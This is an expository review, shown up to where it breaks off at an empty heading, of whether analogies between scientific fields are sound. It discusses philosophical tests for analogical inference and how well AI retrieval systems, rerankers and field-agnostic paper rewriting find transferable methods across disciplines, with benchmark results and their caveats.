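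"Volume conductor" comes from the study of the body's electrical signals, and seismic waves don't travel through the Earth by electrical conduction. More importantly, the electrical field of a source in the brain reaches every sensor on the scalp practically at once, so there are no travel times to compare. The shared relation holds only because the model's description is loose enough to cover both cases, and it omits the one difference that matters for the algorithm. The more general idea of comparing neighbouring sources so that their common errors cancel might still be worth adapting.

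People also adjust descriptions to improve a match. Petersen and colleagues list several ways to do this, such as grouping eight planets into one object or replacing "follows an elliptical orbit" with "orbits". This often reveals a real correspondence, but a system free to reword both descriptions until they match can find an analogy between almost any two problems.

Two older arguments explain why tighter formal rules don't remove this freedom. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman criticised Bertrand Russell's view that people know only the structure of the physical world. Newman argued that any collection of things has any structure you like, provided it has enough members. For example, Earth and Mars both orbit the sun. A fork, a knife and a spoon have the same structure if someone defines a relation that holds from the knife to the fork and from the spoon to the fork, and nowhere else.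 Unless something limits which relations count, to claim that two systems share a structure is to claim little more than that they have enough parts.

SME matches only relations with the same name, which rules out the cutlery. But someone still has to decide when two relations deserve the same name, and that is a judgement of similarity. In 1972 the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that such judgements are empty until someone specifies the respect in which two things are alike. If every possible grouping of things counts as a property, then any two things share as many properties as any other two. In a world of ten things, for instance, any two of them are both in 256 of the possible groups. A planet and an electron are no more alike than a planet and a teaspoon until someone says which properties matter, and that depends on what the comparison is for.

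Gentner's preference for connected systems is the best structural defence against such accidents, and Gentner (2025) still treats it as a key assumption. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a case in which more shared structure makes an inference weaker. The argument is that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica. Present-day Mars is as cold as Antarctica, so it matches more fully than the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But cold makes life less likely, and the warmer ancient Mars was probably a better place for it. A score that rises because both places are cold would therefore overstate the support for life on present-day Mars.

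### Conditions on the inference

The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that in a good analogical argument, the known similarities must be causally related to the property being inferred, and the two systems must not differ in any essential property or causal relation. She also required some observable likeness, to exclude purely mathematical matches. For example, Mathieu's equation describes both a vibrating elliptical membrane and the balance of an acrobat, but knowing about one allows no predictions about the other.

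The comparison of heat with a fluid is a hard test for these conditions. Heat flows from hot to cold much as water flows from high to low pressure. Water is conserved, so physicists in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries concluded that heat is conserved too. By the middle of the nineteenth century, Joule and others had shown that it isn't, because heat and work can be converted into each other. Hesse's condition rules out the analogy after that discovery but gives no reason to doubt it before. The condition may also be too strict. The fluid analogy had helped physicists develop the theory of heat conduction, and treating heat as conserved gives the right answers when no heat turns into work, so whether a difference is essential depends on the inference. SME can't detect the error either. If its description of water had linked the flow to the conservation of water, the program would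 have proposed that heat is conserved.

Hesse's causal condition also excludes some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including the colour of its light and its ability to melt metal. Pointed metal attracts electricity, so Franklin predicted that it would also attract lightning. He was right, although nobody knew of a causal connection between the twelve properties and attraction to pointed metal.

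Paul Bartha's articulation model, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, focuses on the reasoning within the familiar system rather than on the likeness between the two systems. The familiar system must have a clear connection between the known similarities and the property to be inferred, which Bartha calls the prior association. This connection can be a cause, a proof, a function or a strong correlation. There must also be potential for generalisation, meaning that nothing known about the new system would break the connection.

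Bartha's conditions work well on an example from geometry, where causes play no role. Among rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area, which suggests that the cube has the largest volume among boxes with the same surface area. Counting similarities between rectangles and boxes doesn't help to test this, but the proof for rectangles does, because its main step also applies to boxes. For a rectangle with sides $a$ and $b$, a fixed perimeter fixes the sum $a+b$. A product of positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal, so $ab$ is largest for a square. For a box with edges $a$, $b$ and $c$, a fixed surface area fixes the sum of three face areas, $ab+bc+ca$. The product of these areas is $(abc)^2$, the square of the volume, so by the same step the volume is largest when the three areas are equal, which makes the box a cube.

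The same conditions exclude matches in form alone. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, and "is as long as", applied to line segments, are both symmetric and transitive. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect line segments of the same length to do so. Symmetry and transitivity don't explain why the swans gather, so there is no prior association to carry over to the line segments.

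Heat is harder for Bartha's model. In 1800 a physicist could point to a clear connection between flow and conservation in fluids and knew of no fact about heat that broke it. The analogy therefore passes, although its conclusion is false. Bartha accepts this kind of result because he intends the model only to identify hypotheses worth investigating. That is useful to a laboratory that can test thirty ideas out of four thousand, but it doesn't determine which thirty to test.

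Norton (2021), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, doubts that any general test can succeed, because each attempt adds conditions to exclude the latest bad example and someone still has to weigh those conditions by judgement. Norton holds that an analogical inference is only as good as the particular fact about both systems that supports it. In the diffusion example, the fact is that both problems concern probability distributions that change in small random steps, whereas no comparable fact covers images and sewage.

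In the 1930s physicists compared the nucleus of an atom to a drop of liquid. A drop has surface tension, which holds it together and gives it an energy proportional to its surface area. If a nucleus has a similar energy, it should be stable as long as $Z^2/A$ is below about 42, where $Z$ is the number of protons and $A$ is the number of protons and neutrons. For uranium-238 the ratio is $92^2/238$, or about 36, which is close enough to the limit to explain why uranium splits easily. The same comparison also predicts the energies at which a nucleus can vibrate, but the predicted energies are too far apart. Both predictions use the same mapping between molecules and nuclear particles. Physicists learned by comparing each prediction with measurements that the mapping supports the inference about splitting but not the one about vibration.

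Another of Norton's examples shows how narrow the supporting fact can be. Engineers use friction in a pipe, which is easy to measure, to estimate how much heat the fluid loses to the pipe's walls, which is hard to measure. The assumption behind this, known as the Reynolds analogy, is that the same process transports momentum and heat. It can be written as an equation between a measure of friction, $f$, and a measure of heat transfer, $St$:

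$$f/8=St$$

Experiments showed that the equation is roughly right for gases in turbulent flow and wrong for liquids and for smooth flow. A search system given only the statement that "friction and heat transfer are analogous" could not determine in which pipes the analogy holds.

Norton's approach helps researchers least when they most need guidance, before anyone knows the relevant fact. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis. Asking for the fact that would support the inference amounts to asking what life requires, which was the open question. Norton might reply that such an argument is weak until someone finds out more. Bartha's (2020) reply, *Norton's material theory of analogy*, calls the theory a "minimalist model".

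Some scientific analogies have succeeded without a known physical basis. Physicists developed the renormalisation group, a method for relating a system's behaviour at different scales, partly by comparing statistical mechanics with quantum field theory. The philosopher Doreen Fraser finds substantial physical differences between the two and concludes that the reasoning relied on mathematical form alone. A filter that rejected every purely formal match would have rejected this one. But the two theories shared detailed mathematics that physicists could calculate with, which is far more than a shared verb or a small pattern of links.

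Cosine similarity and mapping scores don't measure whether these conditions hold. A system could do more by stating the exact inference it proposes, why the method works in its original field, and what fact about the new field would let it work there, since a specialist can check these claims. In the earthquake example, the third claim would have to be that brain signals reach different sensors at measurably different times, which an expert on brain signals would reject immediately.

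### Biological materials and Beethoven's Ninth Symphony

In *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Generative Knowledge Extraction*, Buehler (2024) used generative AI to turn 1,000 papers on biological materials into a knowledge graph, in which nodes stand for concepts and links for relations between them. Buehler then mapped part of it onto a graph of Beethoven's Ninth Symphony, with shared structure as the only requirement. The mapping was an isomorphism, which pairs nodes so that linked nodes in one graph always correspond to linked nodes in the other.

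According to MIT News, the method uncovered "shared patterns of complexity and order" in living systems and the symphony. Buehler told the outlet that the method reveals "entirely new ideas, concepts, and designs that were previously unimaginable". He also wrote that AI makes it possible to "rigorously explore" relationships between areas such as science and art, in the abstract of a talk for the Ontolog Forum's *Ontology Summit 2024 Foundations and Architectures*.

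An isomorphism is mathematically rigorous, since anyone can check whether the links correspond. But it places no condition on what the nodes and links mean, so Newman's objection applies almost unchanged. Buehler also reports that the graph of materials is scale-free, which means that a few concepts have very many links and most have few. This makes large matches easy to find. If two graphs each have a concept with fifty neighbours, both contain a star with fifty arms. The arms of the two stars can be paired in $50!$ equally good ways, so the structure gives no reason to pair a particular protein with a particular musical theme.

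To test whether the resemblance is more than chance, a researcher could randomly rewire both graphs while keeping each node's number of links unchanged, then search again for the largest shared pattern. If the rewired graphs often share patterns as large as the original, the match reflects the number of links per node and isn't evidence of anything specific to materials or music. The researcher could also replace the symphony with unrelated subjects, such as a football season or a tax code, and use the same AI to build their graphs. If these match the materials graph equally well, the shared pattern may come from the way the model turns any text into a graph.

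A fair baseline also has to cover the interpretation, because people and language models are good at explaining why two things correspond. A researcher could shuffle the pairs of concepts and ask for explanations of both the original and shuffled mappings. If judges who don't know which is which find the explanations equally convincing, then a convincing explanation is not evidence for the original pairing.

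A mapping could pass all these tests and still be useless for designing materials, since two systems can share an unusual structure without sharing anything that transfers from one to the other. To be useful, the mapping would need to produce specific predictions, such as that a certain arrangement of fibres makes a material tougher, and these would have to succeed more often than predictions from shuffled mappings. "Shared patterns of complexity and order" is too vague to test, because no measurement of a material could show it to be wrong.

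## Benchmarks that test whether search finds transferable ideas

Researchers can test a search method without first deciding what makes an analogy valid. If they know which paper from another field helped with each problem, they can count how often the search finds that paper. Citations record many such cases, because researchers who borrow a method usually cite its source. Jung and colleagues used citations to build a benchmark (a standard set of test problems with known answers) with 1,300 problems from 26 fields. That is about 14 times as many problems as in the closest earlier collection.

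### Finding real transfers in citations

Jung and colleagues started from OpenAlex, a public catalogue that assigns each paper up to three of about 4,500 topics. They drew equal numbers of papers from high-impact venues in every field and listed the citations between papers with no topic in common. A language model then read both abstracts and the sentences containing the citation. It kept a pair only if it could match objects and relations in the two problems and the citing paper used, or could have used, the cited paper's contribution. The model rejected about 91 percent of the pairs, mostly because the citation only gave background. For example, a paper on crop disease might cite an economist's estimate of lost harvests in its opening sentence and use nothing else from the economist's paper.

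A second check removed pairs in which the citing paper hadn't used the contribution. For each remaining pair, a language model wrote a query of about twenty words that states the problem and leaves out the borrowed idea. The model then rated from 0 to 3 how well the cited paper could solve the problem as written, and only pairs rated 2 or 3 remained. The two papers come from different fields in about 80 percent of the final pairs, and from different topics within the same field in the rest.

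Each test problem comes with 151 candidates, one right answer and 150 hard negatives. Fifty of the hard negatives share a topic with the problem, fifty share a topic only with the right answer, and fifty share a topic with neither. The second group makes it harder to succeed by guessing the answer's field. Jung and colleagues first took hard negatives from papers that the citing paper mentions but that failed the analogy check. They then added papers that three retrievers, models that run a low-compute first search, ranked highly for the query. A paper qualified as a hard negative only if a language model rated its usefulness 0 or 1.

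A human annotator also judged samples of the pairs and the hard negatives. The annotator's agreement with the language model was between 0.84 and 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Existing retrievers, a reranker and retraining

The main score is Recall@10, which here is the share of problems for which the right paper appears among the first ten candidates. Random ordering would score about 7 percent (10/151).

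| Search method | Right paper ranked first | Right paper in first ten |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1% | 7% |
| SPECTER2, trained on citations | 2% | 9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, general-purpose | 4% | 12% |
| BM25, which matches words | 4% | 16% |
| LateOn, with a vector for each token | 9% | 19% |
| Gemini Embedding, general-purpose | 10% | 26% |
| inf-retriever-v1-pro, trained for questions that need reasoning | 12% | 26% |
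| MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a language model used as a reranker | 58% | 81% |

SPECTER2, a model built for scientific papers, barely beat random order and did worse than plain word matching. Even with the best retriever, the first result for 88 percent of the problems was a hard negative, a paper that looked relevant but didn't help.

The reranker cut the same 151 candidates to ten in two elimination rounds, then scored those ten one at a time. Its much higher score suggests that the titles and abstracts contain enough information to identify most of the right papers, and that the retrievers fail to use it.

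Training the models on successful transfers removes much of this failure. After Jung and colleagues retrained three existing embedding models on another 10,573 pairs from the same process, Recall@10 rose from 12 to 50 percent for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, from 17 to 69 percent for the larger Qwen3-Embedding-4B, and from 25 to 70 percent for llama-embed-nemotron-8b. The architectures did not change, so a single vector per paper can capture far more of what makes an idea transferable than it did before retraining.

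Not all extra training has this effect. When Jung and colleagues trained the smallest model on the same number of web searches, scientific citations or reasoning questions, it reached at most 13 percent. When they left one of four broad domains, such as the health sciences, out of the training data, the 4B model still gained between 38 and 54 percentage points on that domain.

Two simpler remedies helped less. The first was to discard every candidate on the problem's own topic. After Jung and colleagues removed those fifty papers, the best retriever's Recall@10 was 3.6 times the chance rate for the smaller pool, compared with about 3.9 times before, so papers on the same topic were not the only source of error. The second was to rewrite the query. In a technique called HyDE, a language model writes an imaginary document that would answer the query, and the search looks for real documents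 that resemble it. Combined with word matching, HyDE raised Recall@10 from 16 to 44 percent, the best result for any kind of rewriting. The imaginary document can supply another field's vocabulary, but only if the language model draws on the right field.

### Reasons to discount the scores

The retrievers score low partly because of how the test was built. Most hard negatives are in the list because a similarity search ranked them highly, while the right answers were included regardless of their rank. SPECTER2's 9 percent therefore doesn't mean that it searches the whole literature almost at random. Jung and colleagues rebuilt the lists, leaving out each of the three retrievers used to select negatives in turn, and no score changed by more than four points. But the other two retrievers still chose papers for their similarity to the query, so this check doesn't rule out the effect.

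Because of this selection, a retrained model could also score well by preferring whichever candidate looks least like the query. Results on other tests suggest that this shortcut doesn't explain all of the improvement. On AnaloBench, the story-matching test, retraining raised a ranking score by 0.04 to 0.12 on a scale of 0 to 1, while training on the three ordinary datasets lowered it. Most of that gain disappeared for the two Qwen models when Jung and colleagues trained them without hard negatives. The improvement on AnaloBench is still much smaller than on the benchmark itself.

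The reranker's 81 percent should also be discounted. Language models decided which papers count as useful, and the reranker is a language model making nearly the same judgement, so its score partly measures agreement between models. Its training data also probably included many of the citing papers, which date from 2010 to 2025, while the reranker dates from 2026. It may therefore be recalling some connections, such as the relevance of physics to diffusion models, rather than discovering them.

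Like the training pairs, the test includes only connections that someone has already made. The candidate list also always contains an answer. Petersen and colleagues distinguish retrieval (finding a possible analogue) from mapping (working out what corresponds to what), and point out that a ready-made list of options removes the need for retrieval. In a real search there may be nothing useful to find, in which case the system should propose nothing. Recall@10 never penalises a system for proposing ten papers, even though at least nine of them are always wrong in this test.

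### Asking researchers what inspired them

Other benchmarks define the right answer as a paper that inspired a project, whatever the paper's field. *ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 184 lead authors of 207 recent computer science papers which earlier papers had advanced their projects or could have done so. *MUSES* (Pandey, Kwon and Yu, 2026) gave systems only a researcher's past publications, without a research question, and asked them to predict the literature of the next paper. It also describes ResearchBench, in which a system receives a research question and a survey of earlier work and looks for the inspirations among 75 candidates. *MOOSE-Star* (Yang and Bing, 2026) adapted ResearchBench's design, added stricter quality checks and tested newer models.

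| Benchmark | Who identifies the right papers | Candidates | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | The project's authors | 190,896 | 48% of right papers in the first 20 |
| Pandey and colleagues, main test | The next paper's reference list | 2.33 million | At least one newly cited paper in the first 100, for 37% of cases |
| Yang and Bing | Language models, from the paper's citations | 15 | Right paper chosen for 55% of questions |

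The scores aren't comparable because the tasks and lists differ too much. The 48 percent is the best result only among models trained before the projects were published. Claude Fable 5.1, which may have seen the finished papers in training, reached 51 percent as a search agent that could issue queries, look at the results and search again. An agent built on the older GPT-4.1 reached 42 percent, less than an embedding model achieved with a single search. Kim and colleagues attribute this to coverage, since an agent can consider only the papers its searches return, however well it reasons.

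Kim and colleagues also compared the papers that authors credited with those they had reviewed and rejected. The rejected papers were at least as similar to the research question, both in shared words and in cosine similarity. Yet a search by cosine similarity had ranked about half the credited papers in the top 20 of 190,896, where random ranking would place about one in ten thousand. Embedding similarity therefore greatly narrowed the search but did not help choose among the plausible papers that remained.

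The way Kim and colleagues gathered candidates affects both findings. Authors reviewed papers from their own reference lists and uncited papers that word matching or the model Qwen3-Embedding-8B had retrieved. Some of the rejected papers were therefore candidates because they were similar to the question. This process also favours Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The model scored highest on questions about a particular subfield, where 44 percent of the credited papers are uncited, but it did slightly worse than a smaller version on questions about a project's central problem, where nearly all the credited papers come from the reference list.

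The right papers are also harder to recognise when authors, rather than language models, decide what counts. Kim and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro each finished paper with its bibliography and asked which earlier papers had inspired it. Gemini identified only 32 percent of the papers that the authors credited for the central question. In a small comparison on one project, coauthors identified between 43 and 60 percent of the papers that the first author had chosen, so a perfect score may be impossible. Hindsight may also distort authors' memories of what helped.

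HyDE improved the results in Jung and colleagues' test but worsened them in this one. With GPT-4.1 writing the imaginary documents and a Gemini embedding model doing the search, the share of right papers in the first twenty fell from 40 to 23 percent or less on the central questions. The difference may be due to the experiments' different search methods. It may also be that many of the solutions were already in the training data of the newer language model Jung and colleagues used, while GPT-4.1's training ended before any of the projects in Kim and colleagues' collection appeared.

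Yang and Bing show how much lookalikes matter even to a model that reads every candidate. Each of their questions has one right paper and fourteen wrong ones. In the standard version, about a third of the wrong papers resemble the right one or share keywords with the research background, and the others are random. Replacing all the wrong papers with random ones had a large effect:

| Model | Standard list | Only random wrong papers |
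|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 85% |

Yang and Bing acknowledge that some of the lookalikes may be equally good inspirations that the original researchers did not use, so a wrong choice is not necessarily a spurious connection. Training also helped on this task, raising a small language model's score from 28 to 54 percent after about 152,000 examples, close to the best of the much larger models.

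In Pandey and colleagues' test, a system has even less to work with, because it must predict what a researcher will read for a project that nobody has described. The most successful method followed citation links outward from the researcher's earlier papers. Success meant finding one newly cited paper among a hundred suggestions, which is a lenient standard. SPECTER2 met it in 32 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent for ranking papers by popularity alone, so past work is informative. But SPECTER2 found, on average, only 9 percent of the new papers that a researcher went on to cite. Adding the next paper's title to the query raised SPECTER2's success rate by 7 to 21 percentage points, depending on how Pandey and colleagues defined the right answers, and adding the abstract raised it by another 10 to 12. A statement of the problem evidently contains information that the researcher's earlier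 papers lack.

Pandey and colleagues also asked authors which works had shaped their papers, and the answers cast doubt on labels derived from citations. A classifier used each paper's descriptions of the works it cited to identify those whose ideas, framing or methods the paper built on. It identified only 7.6 percent of the works that authors had named as influences and for which the citing text was available. In a subset of papers with complete reference lists, 89 of the 839 works that authors named were not cited at all. Like the classifier, Jung and colleagues' process relies on citing sentences, though it also uses abstracts, so it may miss many real transfers that authors describe only briefly.

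### What a reranker can recover

Although language models are much better at choosing among candidates, having them read every candidate is impractical. For one problem and Pandey and colleagues' 2.33 million candidates, that would take about 15,000 times as much reading as Jung and colleagues' reranker did. A search that needs less computation therefore has to come first, and a reranker can't recover a paper that the search has left out. In Jung and colleagues' test, a reranker given only the best existing retriever's first ten papers could find the right one for at most 26 percent of the problems.

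Sharon and Hope (2026), in *RATIO*, measured how often retrieval and reranking each miss the right answer. They looked in computer science papers for phrases such as "to address this issue", which link a sentence stating a problem to a sentence offering a solution. They removed the phrase and had a system search for the solution sentence in a pool of 404,371. A retriever retrained for this task put the right sentence in its top hundred results for 61 percent of the problems. GPT-5-mini then reranked each hundred and, where the right sentence was present, ranked it in the top ten 85 percent of the time. Together, the two stages succeeded for 52 percent of the problems, and most of the failures came from retrieval.

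Kim and colleagues found a similar limit when they replaced some of a retriever's wrong results with correct papers it had missed. Every reranker can benefit from this change, but the stronger ones benefited more. Better language models will therefore do little for discovery if the retriever misses the papers they need.

Sharon and Hope also tested the search with its intended users. Five graduate students judged results for 125 queries without knowing which list came from the retrained model. The first ten results included something useful for 48 percent of the queries before retraining and 81 percent after. This is better evidence for retraining than a score on automatically generated labels, although the students were looking for inspiration within computer science, not for methods from distant fields.

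For 65 percent of the queries, the retrained model's first ten results contained a useful sentence other than the official answer, usually from a different paper. A benchmark that accepts only one answer per problem can therefore count good suggestions as errors. Jung and colleagues reduce this risk by rating every candidate for usefulness, which is possible for 151 papers but not for a whole library.

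### Stories with misleading resemblances

Older tests of analogy seemed to show that language models themselves couldn't identify analogies beyond surface similarity. *Scientific and Creative Analogies in Pretrained Language Models* (Czinczoll, Yannakoudakis and colleagues, 2022) introduced SCAN, a set of analogies that match several attributes and relations across dissimilar domains. Models of the time, such as BERT and GPT-2, scored poorly on it. ParallelPARC (2024) paired paragraphs about scientific processes and added deliberately misleading alternatives, which confused language models but not people.

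AnaloBench, also from 2024, has 340 pairs of analogous stories by human writers. Larger models did better on it, but *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) reports that this advantage shrank as the stories grew longer. Length matters for science because a paper's abstract, like a long story, contains many details irrelevant to the relation being matched.

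More recent models do much better on a comparable test. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) tested models on stories that illustrate proverbs. Each model was given one story and had to score twenty others. Some of the twenty illustrated the same proverb with different characters and events, and some of the wrong ones resembled the first story on the surface. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both had a mean average precision of about 0.82, where 1 means that every matching story ranked above all the others.

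Ranking by the cosine similarity of embeddings from the small Llama 3 models scored about 0.32. That comparison is rough, because the candidate lists may have differed and the Llama models were not trained for retrieval. When McGovern and colleagues asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to score the stories directly, it ranked a matching story above a non-matching one only 45 percent of the time, slightly below chance. A reranker's advantage over an embedding therefore depends on how capable the language model is, as well as on reading both texts together.

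## Matching papers after removing the vocabulary of their field

A language model can't compare every pair of papers in a large library, but it can read every paper once. Kulikowski used about forty calls to a language model to rewrite 501 papers, a dozen at a time, whereas the collection contains 125,250 pairs. Each rewritten text describes what the paper computes and leaves out its field and the names of its methods. An ordinary text search then compares these descriptions. Jung and colleagues rewrote only the query, not the collection.

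### A paper without its field

The model has to describe the objects a paper's method operates on, the quantity it estimates or optimises, and how it works mathematically. PageRank, for example, becomes "the stationary distribution of a damped random walk on a weighted graph". Earlier systems for finding analogies between papers describe each paper's purpose and mechanism but keep the vocabulary of its field.

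Kulikowski's main example comes from pharmacokinetics, the study of how drugs move through the body. The paper's abstract compares two methods for modelling a population of patients. Each patient absorbs and clears a drug at different rates, and researchers have only a few noisy measurements from which to infer how these rates vary across the population. In the rewritten version, patients become "entities" and their rates become hidden "parameter vectors" drawn from an unknown distribution $F$. If $y_i$ stands for the measurements from entity $i$ and $\theta$ for its parameters, the task is to find the distribution that makes the measurements most likely:

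$$\max_F\ \sum_i \log \int p(y_i\mid\theta)\,dF(\theta)$$

Nothing in this formula is specific to drugs. Researchers in astronomy and machine learning solve the same problem when they work out which mixture of hidden sources produced their data. The embedding of the rewritten drug paper is close to those of papers from both fields.

The model also assigns each paper a set of labels, called facets, such as the type of data it uses and whether it estimates, predicts or searches for something. Kulikowski calls the description and the labels together a fingerprint. One label names the paper's field, but the results barely depend on that label.

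### Results on known matches

The benchmark has 109 papers in 18 families. Each family consists of papers from different fields that use the same mathematical method, along with distractors from the same fields that use different mathematics. Two papers from different fields count as a real match if they belong to the same family.

The score is average precision, which is the average, over all real matches in the ranked list, of the share of pairs up to and including that match that are real. If the only two real matches are at ranks 1 and 4, the score is (1 + 2/4)/2, or 0.75. A random order would score about 0.04 on this benchmark.

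| Text compared | Word matching | MiniLM, general-purpose | Qwen3-Embedding, general-purpose | SPECTER, trained on citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 0.222 | 0.203 | 0.226 | 0.095 |
| Description of the computation | 0.513 | 0.407 | 0.439 | 0.300 |
| Whole fingerprint | 0.557 | 0.384 | 0.462 | 0.334 |

Rewriting the papers improved every search method, and plain word matching, which gives rare words more weight, did best. SPECTER did worst on abstracts, as expected, because its training groups papers by field. Adding the labels to the description helped little, and with 109 papers the improvement could be due to chance.

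The improvement could come from removing the field's vocabulary or from focusing on the computation. To separate the two, Kulikowski had a smaller language model write one set of descriptions that kept the field's words and another that didn't. With word matching, the score rose from 0.222 for abstracts to 0.314 for descriptions with the field's words and 0.352 for those without, so most of the gain came from describing the computation. With SPECTER, it rose from 0.095 to 0.151 to 0.255, so removing the words mattered more. MiniLM showed the same pattern as SPECTER. An embedding that has learned to group papers by field apparently still does so while any of the field's words remain.

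The matches don't depend on sharing a famous name either. A paper on ranking sports teams mentions PageRank but not eigenvector centrality, and its closest match from another field is the paper on Eigenfactor, which never mentions PageRank. A political science paper that infers legislators' positions from their votes matches a paper on recommending products from users' ratings. Both explain a large, mostly empty table with a few hidden dimensions.

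*Relational Visual Similarity* (2025) applies a similar idea to images. It assembled 532 groups of images that share a pattern, trained a model to write captions that describe the pattern without naming the objects, and used such captions to train a similarity measure. It used groups because a shared pattern is hard to describe from a single image. Kulikowski also gave the language model papers in groups, about a dozen at a time, to keep its labels consistent. Papers from one family that shared a batch may also have been given more similar wording, raising the scores.

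### Changing the field or the computation

A description without field terms might still reveal the field, for instance through typical phrases. To test this, Kulikowski chose ten papers from ten families and had a second language model rewrite each of them twice. One version moved the paper to a different field but kept the computation, and the other kept the field but replaced the computation. For the drug paper, the first version could replace patients with batteries and drug concentrations with voltages. The second could keep the patients and the drug but train a classifier on them.

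Kulikowski then measured the cosine similarity between each new version and the original:

| Text compared | New field, same computation | Same field, new computation |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Abstract | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The fingerprint changed more when the computation changed, while the abstract changed by a similar amount in both cases. The two texts differed in the expected direction for eight of the ten papers.

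This is good evidence that the fingerprint depends more on the computation than on the field, but the test is probably easier than a real search. A language model told to preserve a computation will tend to describe it in the same order and with the same level of detail. Research groups that arrive at the same method independently may use different notation, emphasise different steps and leave out different assumptions. Both language models are also Anthropic's Claude models, so they may describe computations in similar ways.

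### An open search among 501 papers

The benchmark contains only papers that Kulikowski selected around known matches. For a more realistic test, Kulikowski added 392 unlabelled papers, including 64 chosen because they were non-mathematical. The system skipped 80 papers in which it found no computational structure and ranked the 82,786 pairs of papers from different fields that remained.

Known matches filled 23 of the first 30 places, so the method can pick them out of a larger collection. To see whether it could find new ones, Kulikowski excluded every pair of two benchmark papers. Three Claude models of different sizes then judged the 30 highest-ranked pairs that remained, along with 30 random pairs. They read only the abstracts, didn't know how each pair was selected, and decided by majority. They accepted three of the top five pairs and eight of the top 30, but none of the random ones.

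| Rank | Accepted pair | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tracking a spacecraft's position and orientation; estimating orientation | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | Wavelet analysis of gravitational-wave data; a wavelet method that tolerates outliers | 3 of 3 |
| 4 | Cooperation in evolutionary games; competition between strategies in finance | 2 of 3 |
| 9 | Two comparisons of stock-forecasting models | 2 of 3 |
| 13 | Two ways to estimate a frequency spectrum, one Bayesian and one using deep learning | 3 of 3 |
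| 16 | Optimisation without gradients; gradient descent on dependent data | 3 of 3 |
| 19 | Bayesian optimisation; kernel methods | 3 of 3 |
| 20 | Networks with a few very connected nodes; Zipf's law | 2 of 3 |

Real matches are probably rare in such a collection, and if so, eight out of 30 is a high yield. But the papers in several of these pairs are not very distant from each other. A specialist in spacecraft tracking probably knows the literature on estimating orientation, and the two stock-forecasting papers share a subject as well as a computation. The judges decided whether each connection was valid but did not assess whether it was new to anyone.

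Their verdicts are also uncertain. The judges accepted 20 of the 23 known matches in the first ranking, so they may reject some real connections. It is harder to tell how often they accept false ones, because random pairs are easy to reject. A stricter comparison would have them judge the pairs that rank highest when the search uses ordinary abstracts. The judges also belong to the same family as the model that wrote the fingerprints, so the same resemblances could mislead them.

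The judges accepted no matches below rank 20. These were usually rejected, again, because the papers shared a general approach but not a problem. Removing the field's vocabulary can create such matches. Without words such as "payment" and "galaxy", a paper on detecting fraud and one on sorting galaxies by shape might both become "fits a function to labelled examples and assigns new items to classes", which describes thousands of papers.

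### Requiring more facets to agree

One way to remove such matches is to also require the labels to agree. The strict filter, which kept 33 of the benchmark's 1,000 highest-ranked pairs, requires agreement on four facets: the structure of the computation, the type of data, the treatment of uncertainty and the form of the problem. Looser settings keep more pairs. The counts below are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

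| Facets that must agree | Pairs left | Real matches among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 183 | 0.18 | 0.87 |
| At least one | about 845 | 175 | 0.21 | 0.83 |
| At least two | about 516 | 142 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| At least three | about 160 | 85 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| All four | 33 | 31 | 0.94 | 0.15 |

The early steps remove few real analogies. Requiring one facet to agree removes about 155 pairs, of which only eight are real. The last step removes roughly 127 more, of which 54 are real. Someone who can test only a few ideas might accept that loss, but it is too large for anyone who wants to know whether another field has solved a problem.

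In the larger collection, only 62 percent of the known matches were among the first 1,000 pairs and so reached the filter. When the search used abstracts, 23 percent did.

The filter also depends on how finely the language model labels papers. Claude Opus did worse than the smaller, cheaper Claude Haiku because it made finer distinctions, giving different labels to papers in the same family. In the larger collection, a score that combined text and labels reached an average precision of 0.330 with Haiku and 0.159 with Opus. Kulikowski concludes that consistent labels work better than detailed ones, but acknowledges that the families are deliberately broad. If some of Opus's distinctions mark real differences between problems, the benchmark lowers its score for correct labels. Coarse labels may also let through more pairs that share only a general approach.

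### Four methods carried across fields

Kulikowski also carried out four transfers, each replacing one field's specialised method with another field's standard one. The most convincing concerns drug dosing. A pharmacokinetics laboratory had developed its own program, NPAG, to estimate how drug absorption and clearance vary among patients. Kulikowski implemented a standard method for estimating mixtures in about sixty lines of code and ran it on NPAG's own example, which has 139 measurements from 20 people who took the antibiotic rifapentine. The new code's clearance estimate was 3.90 litres per hour, compared with NPAG's 4.00. The other three estimates differed by 2 to 8 percent.

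The other transfers used synthetic data or special cases:

- A method from recommender systems replaced an economic method for estimating what would have happened without an intervention. It reduced the error by 69 percent, on artificial data with the kind of structure the method assumes.
- A machine-learning method reproduced kriging, which geologists use to estimate values between measured locations.
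- A program for aligning biological sequences computed edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one word into another.

These transfers show that software from one field can work in another when two papers share a computation, but not that the search can discover such cases. Kulikowski had already traced the dosing connection through citations and included it in the benchmark, and other researchers had established the remaining three equivalences. None of the eight pairs from the open search has had a comparable test.

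### Claims, triples and plain text

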